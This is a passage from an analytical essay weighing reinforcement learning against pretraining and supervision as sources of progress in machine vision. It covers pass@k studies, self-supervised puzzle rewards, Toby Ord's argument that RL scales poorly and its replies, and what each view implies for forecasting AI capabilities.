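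The agent needed about 38 days of play per game, while the human tester had about two hours of practice. The comparison exaggerates how inefficient RL is, because the human already had a lifetime of visual experience. It also illustrates the value of pretraining.

Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) argued in *Loss is its own Reward* that most of this experience goes into learning features. They trained Atari agents, then erased only the output parameters, which turn features into actions and predictions of future score. When they resumed training, the agents recovered far faster than they had first learned. Learning the features was evidently the slow part, although the agents had learned those from reward too.

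To speed up that part, the researchers pretrained the network on what an agent sees during random play. It had three tasks:

- predicting whether the reward at a step was positive, negative or zero
- spotting which frame in a short sequence came from another moment
- working out which actions the agent had taken between frames

Pretraining on all three made learning 2.7 times as data-efficient over the first 10 million steps of RL, but only 1.3 times over the full 60 million. That fits the pretraining data, which came from random play and so never reached the later parts of most games. Reconstructing the screen with a variational autoencoder, a common method, mostly did harm. Tasks based on single images, such as solving jigsaws or restoring colour, had no effect in preliminary experiments.

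Later agents trained on self-supervised losses and reward together, and several reported large gains. Li, Shang and colleagues, in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper, tested whether the losses deserved the credit. Many of these agents also used image augmentation, which shifts or crops each screen image slightly before the network learns from it. The researchers gave every agent the same data and the same augmentation, then added self-supervised losses of four kinds:

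- matching two views of an image, as DINO does
- recognising rotated or shuffled images
- reconstructing images, including masked ones
- predicting actions, rewards or the next screen

No single loss brought a meaningful improvement over augmentation alone. An automated search for the best weighted combination of losses, which ran each candidate with five random seeds, did not help meaningfully either. No loss or augmentation was best across all the simulated control tasks, Atari and a real robot.

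This does not show that agents need only reward, because augmentation builds in human knowledge about images without a separate loss. It trains the network to treat a shifted screen as the same situation, which is much of what a student network learns from DINO's crops. The self-supervised losses also used only the agent's own experience, so the study provides little evidence about encoders pretrained on billions of photographs.

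*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) presents an agent called Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch and without human examples. The task takes a long chain of steps. Dreamer learns to reconstruct what it sees and to predict what will happen next, then practises inside its own predictions. In tests of which signals shaped its features, reconstruction mattered much more than reward, so Dreamer shows that RL can succeed without pretraining but not that an agent can learn to see from reward alone. Its practice inside predictions may explain the contrast with the 2022 study, whose agents used their self-supervised losses only to improve features.

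Large pretrained models have so far had less effect on this part of RL. *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which asks whether a closed decision-making model can serve inside an RL agent, notes that researchers had used pretrained models as a direct source of values or actions only in text-based tasks and had not yet demonstrated this on continuous control or pixel-based benchmarks.

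### What reward-trained features look like

A network trained from scratch by reward can also represent different things from networks trained in other ways. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel et al., 2021) examines a simulated rat-like animal that learned by RL to escape from a bowl, jump over gaps, tap an orb twice with the right delay, and forage in a maze. The study also trained seven networks of the same design as the animal's visual network, each in a different way, on images the animal had collected. Four learned from labels such as the current task or the animal's orientation. Three learned without labels, two by reconstructing images and one by judging whether two images were consecutive.

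The reward-trained network differed most from the rest. Its units responded more selectively, and its final layer needed about 22 dimensions to capture 85% of the variation in its responses, compared with 1 to 11 for the others.

The researchers then compared all the networks with recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had looked at natural scenes. They used representational similarity analysis, which works as follows:

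1. Show the same images to the mouse and to the network.
2. For each pair of images, measure how different the responses are, which gives one table of differences for a brain area and another for a network layer.
3. Compute the correlation between the two tables.

This avoids matching individual neurons with individual units. The three networks that matched best were the reward-trained one, the one that judged consecutive images, and one trained with labels to predict reward. The second recorded layer of the reward-trained network matched all five brain areas best on average.

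The reward-trained network's lead is uncertain, because Lindsay and colleagues trained only one such network but averaged three of every other type, and some individual consecutive-image networks matched better. The five cortical areas also form a rough hierarchy, so a good model of the mouse should match different areas with different layers. The result supports the claim that reward can produce useful visual features in a small simulated world. It is weak evidence that mice learn to see this way, and a network can resemble a mouse's cortex without being good at reading charts.

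### Creating an ability or adjusting one

*Position* (2026), an ICML paper subtitled *RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused*, argues the opposite and adopts LeCun's cake analogy. On this view, pretraining and supervised examples create abilities, and RL makes a model more reliable at what it can already do some of the time. The paper presents this as a guide to good default practice and does not say that learning from RL first is impossible. It argues that anyone who credits RL with a new ability should compare RL with alternatives given the same compute and check whether earlier training data contributed to the ability.

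Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, supply the main evidence. They use a measure called pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

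$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

RL makes this model far more useful, because most people ask a question only once. But the model can no longer solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in several model families, with several RL algorithms, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. RL models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them as the number of attempts grew. There were many problems that only the original model could solve and very few that only the RL model could. As RL training continued, pass@1 rose while pass@256 did not. The original models also assigned high probability to the RL models' answers. By contrast, models trained on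 a stronger model's answers (distillation) beat the originals even with many attempts.

Go is a poor guide to whether reward can replace pretraining. A language model has many more possible answers to choose from than a Go program does, so it needs pretraining to earn any reward. That pretraining then limits where it searches.

One objection to pass@$k$ is that it can make a model look capable when it is only guessing. Someone who guesses at random among four options solves 99% of questions within 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by requiring code to pass every test, using mathematics problems with complicated answers, and checking some solutions by hand. The checks they list cover only mathematics and code, so guessing remains a larger worry for the visual results.

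*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, disputes the finding itself. They ran RL for much longer than usual on a wider range of text problems, and their model beat the original model at both small and large $k$, including on problems that the original never solved. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore reflect short training on narrow data. Yue and colleagues themselves describe it as a limit of current open-source practice and suggest larger and more varied RL training to overcome it.

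Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, offer a theory of how adjustment can still matter a great deal. Their main example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The training data mix short solutions with a few long ones that work through the steps. When long solutions are rare, a model trained only to predict the next token needs extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task. RL afterwards lets the model generalise, and its answers get longer as it generalises. In a simplified case, they prove that this works as long as the long solutions are not exponentially rare. RL still depends on the data containing long solutions, which fits *Position*, but without RL the model would in practice fail to learn the task.

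The coordinate-scene experiment of Ye and colleagues is subject to the same dispute, because the untrained model answered most of the training questions correctly on some attempts.

### Self-supervised puzzles as rewards

Some recent methods use self-supervised tasks to produce the reward. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SSL4RL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO on four puzzles whose answers come from the images themselves:

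- **Rotation:** by how much has someone turned the image?
- **Jigsaw:** how should four shuffled pieces go together?
- **Position:** which quarter of the image did a patch come from?
- **Same image:** do two altered pictures come from one original?

The table gives accuracy afterwards on MMBench, a broad test of questions about images, and on naming an ImageNet object from 200 options.

| Puzzle used as reward | MMBench, 3 billion parameters | MMBench, 7 billion | ImageNet, 3 billion |
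|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.0 | 86.4 | 57.1 |
| Rotation | 80.4 | 87.5 | 58.5 |
| Jigsaw | 77.8 | 87.7 | 60.8 |
| Position | 80.1 | 86.3 | 67.1 |
| Same image | 69.3 | 86.3 | 61.8 |

The smaller model gained up to 7.4 points on MMBench, and the larger one at most 1.4. Guo and colleagues think the puzzles were too easy for the larger model, but jigsaws and position puzzles with up to 25 pieces brought no significant improvement either. The same-image puzzle lowered the smaller model's score until the team altered the pictures more strongly, which raised it to 77.9.

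Their detailed results suggest that much of the gain was not new visual skill. On questions about social relations, such as whether two people are colleagues, the original small model scored 38.4%. Training on any of the four puzzles raised that score above 80%, even the puzzle that lowered the average, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter model already scored 92.4%. Practice at finding which quarter a patch came from can hardly teach a model about colleagues, so it is more likely that the small model already had the ability and something about how it answered was holding it back. On questions about spatial relationships, where practice with positions should help, training on the position puzzle lowered the score from 45.2% to 42.4%.

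The training images for these MMBench results were about 4,000 images from MMBench, without the answers. Adding other images, for a total of about 118,000, raised the position model's score from 80.1 to 82.4, so the method does not depend entirely on the test images.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, made the jigsaw harder. They cut each of 118,000 photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write the correct order. For an answer with $m$ of $K$ pieces in the right place, the reward is

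$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = K \\ 0.2\,\dfrac{m}{K} & \text{if } m < K \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is not a valid ordering} \end{cases}$$

Placing five of the nine pieces correctly earns a reward of 0.11. Without partial credit, a model that guessed among the 362,880 possible orders would nearly always fail all 16 attempts at a question, and GRPO would have no successes to compare with failures. The researchers also had models put six shuffled video clips in order and rank six points in a scene by distance. They trimmed the ends of each clip so that models couldn't just match the last frame of one clip to the first frame of the next. They report substantial improvements in perceiving fine detail, understanding the order of events, and judging spatial relations.

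In these methods, the target comes from unlabelled images, as in self-supervised learning, but the model learns by trying answers and receiving a reward. Whether the gain from the puzzles counts as representation learning or RL therefore depends on whether we define the two by where the target comes from or by how the model learns.

The choice of algorithm does change what the model learns from. The correct order of nine pieces carries about 18.5 bits, and SFT would use all of them. The graded reward can take only nine values, so it carries at most 3.2 bits per attempt. RL discards most of the information, but it lets the model work out its own reasoning on the way to the answer. Training one copy of a model on the puzzles with SFT and another with GRPO would show whether that freedom makes up for the lost information.

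The puzzles also expose a weakness in the distinction between creating and adjusting an ability. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) found that VLMs did no better than chance on two-piece jigsaws. After RL training they solved them almost perfectly and improved on three-piece jigsaws, which they had not practised. A model that guesses between two orders is rewarded on half its attempts, so RL has correct answers to reinforce even if the model cannot tell how the pieces fit. Measured by pass@$k$, guessing alone would "solve" 99% of these puzzles within seven attempts. RL can therefore teach something new when lucky answers are common, as they are in two-piece jigsaws and, to a lesser degree, in Atari games.

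Even so, these methods still need pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues introduce their jigsaws after pretraining because a model needs a basic understanding of images to solve the puzzles.

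## What the answer implies for forecasting AI capabilities

RL needs a pretrained model, and pretrained models gain a good deal from RL, so a forecast of machine perception can't track only one input. Which source contributes more still matters to forecasters because the inputs grow at very different speeds. A company can multiply its RL compute by ten within months, while the world's supply of AI chips takes more than two years to grow that much. The supply of labels grows only as fast as people, with help from models, can check them.

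### From source to forecast

Getting from a source of progress to a forecast takes five steps:

1. Identify which kind of training, or which tool, produced the recent gains.
2. Find the input it consumes, such as computing power, images or labels.
3. Estimate how fast that input can grow.
4. Measure how much a given increase in the input raises scores.
5. Extend the trend and translate the scores into things a system can do.

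Scores often rise by a roughly constant amount each time an input grows tenfold. If that amount is $b$ points and the input grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the yearly gain is

$$\Delta = b\,\log_{10} g$$

Suppose $b$ is 15, so each tenfold increase in an input adds 15 points. An input that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold in a year and adds 45 points, while one that grows fourfold in a year adds about 9. If growth fell from the first rate to the second, progress would slow by a factor of five even if training worked as well as before. A forecaster who extends last year's scores without checking how fast the input grew can be badly wrong.

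Comparing scores before and after RL measures what RL adds to one pretrained model. On a visual mathematics benchmark, half or more of that gain can appear even when the training images are blank. Extrapolating such gains would forecast better algebra but give little information about perception.

Forecasters usually count the computing power of the final training run as the input, but that leaves out most of what developers spend on computing for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runts took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai in later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If gains come mainly from ideas found in these experiments, the growth of final runs is the wrong thing to track.

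An input's growth rate is hard to extrapolate when the input starts small. A stage that uses 1% as much compute as pretraining can grow tenfold while adding only about 9% to total compute. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and after that the stage can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The effect of an input on capabilities is not stable either. xAI's Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that its training recipe lagged behind those of its rivals.

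The last step depends on the benchmark. Between two generations of Qwen models, the BabyVision score roughly doubled while the score on a more general test of everyday images rose by less than three points.

### Three forecasts for perception

If representation learning is the main source of progress in machine perception, further gains depend on compute, images and video. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Gains should spread across tasks, since one frozen DINOv3 encoder works for segmentation, depth estimation and tracking.

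Gains from scaling vision encoders may be slow. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the largest Web-DINO used about 14 times as much training compute as a smaller one, roughly estimated as parameters times samples, and scored 4.4 points higher on average. That is about 3.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 2.3 points a year if encoder compute grows fourfold annually. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two models, and better images or higher resolution can add more than size does. Still, no gain in that series is comparable to the recent jumps on BabyVision.

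If RL is the main source of progress, gains should come first on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as drawing boxes around objects, reading values from charts, transcribing text and locating points on a rendered plot. A program cannot check a description of a street scene, or a judgement about whether a scan looks unusual, unless someone has recorded the right answer. The scarce input would be questions that cannot be answered without the image and that the model already gets right some of the time.

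If supervision and tools are the main source of progress, its pace depends on labelling and engineering, and scores should rise in steps, when a team releases a dataset or connects a new program. The first phase of the SAM 3 project, for example, produced 4.3 million checked image–phrase pairs. Carion and colleagues measured 90 seconds per pair on pictures of food and drink. At that rate, the phase would have taken about 107,500 hours, or a year's work for 54 people. A large company can easily pay for that. Deciding what to label may be harder, because models improve mostly on the things people chose to label.

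### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

The best-known attempt to follow this argument through for RL concerns language models. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained with RL to write out long reasoning before it answers). Both charts plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to answer each question, which Ord calls inference.

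1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord found similar slopes for other models and benchmarks.
2. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times as much RL.
3. A chart for o3, o1's successor, supports this. Over four tenfold increases in RL compute, scores on another version of AIME went from about 26% to 88%.
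4. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates equate that with 1,000 times more inference. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, a step of that size would take about 1,000,000 times more RL.

The argument uses rounder numbers than the charts do. At 33 points per hundredfold, the 10,000 in the second step becomes about 4,300, and the million in the fourth becomes about 290,000. That is still far beyond any developer's budget, so the rounding doesn't affect the conclusion much. The conversion between pretraining and inference is a bigger weakness, because the argument squares it.

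RL nevertheless seemed an efficient way to improve models because it initially used so little compute. The table follows Ord's reasoning, with the compute used for pretraining set to 1. Each row should improve on the previous one by about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens would.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total for this step |
|---|---|---|
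| 0.01 | 1.01 | n/a |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord places o1 near the first row and o3 near the second, but only as an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the figures. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. Increasing RL compute a millionfold from there would mean replacing each of the 200,000 processors that trained Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 processors. Ord expected one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 to be worthwhile, and said cheap RL scaling would end there.

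He also proposed a mechanism in a companion essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Late in pretraining, each token of text gives a language model about 3 bits of new information. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on long tasks with software, before it learns whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. This is the same comparison as LeCun's cake analogy in different units, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows how many of the 3 bits are useful. Ord raises that objection himself. He expects the shortage of information to limit breadth, so that models become very good at what developers train them on and improve less elsewhere.

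### Replies

The sharpest technical objection appeared in the forum discussion of *How well does RL scale*. If RL yields a fixed fraction of the information that pretraining yields, the curve of score against compute shifts sideways but keeps the same slope, so low information alone can't explain why the RL curve is half as steep. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit the shape of the curve and proposed a fix.

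As DeepSeek-R1 trained, its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If compute per step grows at the same rate, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If scores also follow the logarithm of the number of steps, their slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with constant compute per step. One remedy would be to stop answers from growing. The commenter guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, well short of a million.

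Others objected to comparing RL with inference at all. A weaker model given a hundred times longer to think does not catch up with a stronger one, because its scores level off sooner. RL raises the level at which scores flatten, and it teaches skills for which ordinary text offers no examples, so developers may rationally put most of their compute into it even if each unit brings little improvement. Ord accepts that RL lets models use longer reasoning productively, but argues that somebody then has to pay for that reasoning with every question. He doubts that consumers who spend about a dollar a day will pay a thousand.

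Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how long that burden lasts. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December it took 5 million, at about a third of the cost. At that rate, the cost falls about fivefold per year, the low end of Epoch's rough estimate of five- to tenfold. The reply also calls the evidence on RL scaling thin, because it consists of slopes read from a few points on charts whose axes have no numbers. In a study at much smaller scale, one improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Since a better algorithm can change the slope that much, the slope is a poor basis for extrapolating across six tenfold increases.

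None of Ord's benchmarks involves images, and there are two reasons to expect perception to differ. First, visual questions often have short answers. If a model writes 500 tokens before its reading of a sign is graded, it gets up to 20 times as much information per token as in Ord's example of 10,000. Second, published RL runs on VLMs are very small. *LoopVL* used about 2,800 times as many tokens for supervised fine-tuning as for RL, so RL could be scaled up a thousandfold and still use fewer tokens than fine-tuning. VLMs may therefore still have ahead of them the part of the curve where gains take little compute, provided that more RL improves seeing and not just the reasoning that follows.

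### RL compute in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. It would catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then grow at the same rate, about fourfold annually. The amount of compute RL already used was uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%, though it had first learned from a stronger model's answers.

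Post-training compute has caught up with pretraining compute at least once outside xAI. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), the coding company Cursor reported that it had scaled RL 20-fold without changing the pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining. Scores on its internal benchmark kept rising, most of all on hard tasks. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% is the pretraining of the open model it started from, post-training used almost six times as much compute as pretraining.

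This is evidence against the view that returns would stop once RL compute overtook pretraining compute, but it is weaker evidence against Ord than it looks. Cursor measured its gains on its own test. It also built Composer 2.5 on a base model that another company had pretrained, so matching the pretraining compute with RL cost Cursor far less than it would cost a company with the largest pretraining runs. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with ten times more total compute, which suggests that its engineers don't expect RL on another company's model to be enough.

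Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that gains from RL, like gains from pretraining, rise with the logarithm of the amount of training across a wide variety of tasks. People cite this as evidence against Ord, whose curve is also logarithmic. The disagreement is about the slope, which Amodei did not give.

The size of the compute budget now matters more than how it is split between training stages. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the number of chips sold is growing 2.5-fold. Companies can outpace chip sales for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. If RL compute now grows with the budget, Ord's slope of about 15 AIME points per tenfold increase in RL compute implies a gain of 7 to 9 points a year from RL itself. The gain from o1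 to o3 was 15 points in four months.

Epoch also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. This supports forecasts that longer reasoning will drive progress. But video generation and ordinary chat use some of the same chips, and growth in the number of users takes up part of any increase.

### A forecast from 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, published forecasts of AI progress in both language and vision. He had commissioned them from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate forecasts. They covered four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two used text, the competition math problems in MATH and the general-knowledge exam MMLU. The other two were the video benchmark Something-Something V2 and a test of accuracy on small photographs that an attacker has altered to fool the network.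 Steinhardt reviewed the first year's results in July 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Best result (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something-Something V2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| Altered photographs (CIFAR-10) | 70.4 | 66.1 | −4.3 |

The forecasters predicted progress in vision fairly well but were badly wrong about mathematics. The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a large language model trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers took the most common of many sampled answers, without using RL. A forecaster in 2021 who correctly named pretraining as the source of progress would still have failed to predict the jump, because much of it came from choosing better data and using more compute on each question.

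Progress in vision did not surprise forecasters in this way, and it has been slower since. In 2025 Meta reported 77.3% for V-JEPA 2 on the video test, two points above the best result three years before, although V-JEPA 2 was at a disadvantage because its encoder was frozen. Siméoni and colleagues measured 75.4% for it in their own comparison. Four benchmarks are too few to establish that vision is easier to forecast, but they are a reason not to use the error on one kind of task as a guide to the others.

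### Whether weak perception holds back other abilities

If perception limits what AI agents can do, the sources of progress in perception matter for forecasting much more than scores on image benchmarks. Agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard are a natural test of whether it does. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, gives them 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72% of the tasks. The best model completed 12% when given a text description of the screen's contents, and the best agent working from screenshots alone completed less than 6%. The OSWorld paper identifies difficulty in locating things on the screen as a main cause of failure.

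That looked like a perceptual bottleneck, but scores rose quickly. By late 2025 Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A few weeks later, the same model solved only 14.2% of BabyVision's children's puzzles. Buttons and menus have names, straight edges and fixed places, so an agent can use them well without being able to follow a line through a tangle. It can also read a file with a program instead of looking at it.

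Weak perception may do more harm in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each depends on reading the screen correctly, and errors are independent and never corrected. An agent that reads correctly 98% of the time completes 36% of such tasks, and one that reads correctly 99% of the time completes 61%. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would show the rise from 36% to 61%, while one that gives partial credit for each correct step would show a rise of one point. These scores can lead to opposite forecasts from the same improvement, so forecasters should not combine them in one trend line. Small gains in reliability on easy images may also matter more to agents than large gains on visual puzzles.

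Models have fewer workarounds in robotics, reading medical scans and checking engineering drawings, because the visual information often has no name or text equivalent. A forecast for these tasks based on computer use would be too optimistic.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. This fits Ord's prediction that targeted benchmarks will come to mean less, but several other explanations fit equally well, and the result doesn't show that perception in particular was the reason.

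### Signs that would favour each forecast

Developers could publish most of the measurements in this table without releasing a model.

| Main source | Sign in its favour | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation learning | Replacing only the encoder raises scores on segmentation, depth and questions about images together | Larger encoders trained on more images leave scores flat |
| RL | With the encoder and data fixed, each tenfold increase in RL adds similar gains on images, and blank training images recover little of them | Gains level off, or blank images recover most of them |
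| Supervision and tools | Scores jump when a dataset or tool arrives, and the gap between scores with and without code stays wide | Scores without tools catch up, including on kinds of image that nobody labelled |

Checking the sign for RL takes a run that few groups outside large companies can pay for, because estimating a slope requires at least three or four points spread over a wide range of compute. The sign for tools costs little to check because Alibaba already publishes BabyVision scores with and without code, so the 20-point gap for Qwen3.8-27B can be compared with the gap for the next release. If the gap shrinks while both scores rise, the model is learning to solve visually problems it used to solve with code.

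The results can also support more than one source. An RL run on checkable questions might produce gains that spread to unchecked ones, as when training with *Visual-RFT++* improved detection of kinds of object absent from the training data. RL would then be the source of these gains, but they would be as broad as those expected from representation learning.

### What each side now predicts

In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the current kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. His prediction would be wrong if the leading systems in 2030 were still built around a VLM. LeCun could also be right about representation learning and wrong about language models, since a better video encoder could become part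 of the next VLM.

Advocates of RL disagree about what it should be applied to. Amodei expects continued gains from RL on top of large pretrained language models. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) likewise write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains are coming from more RL compute, while pretraining continues to improve. Silver and Sutton, who had argued that reward is enough, predicted in 2025 that the most capable agents would come to learn mostly from their own experience. Sutton doubts that language models are the right starting point, which puts him closer to LeCun than to Amodei on that question, although LeCun would give reward a much smaller role.
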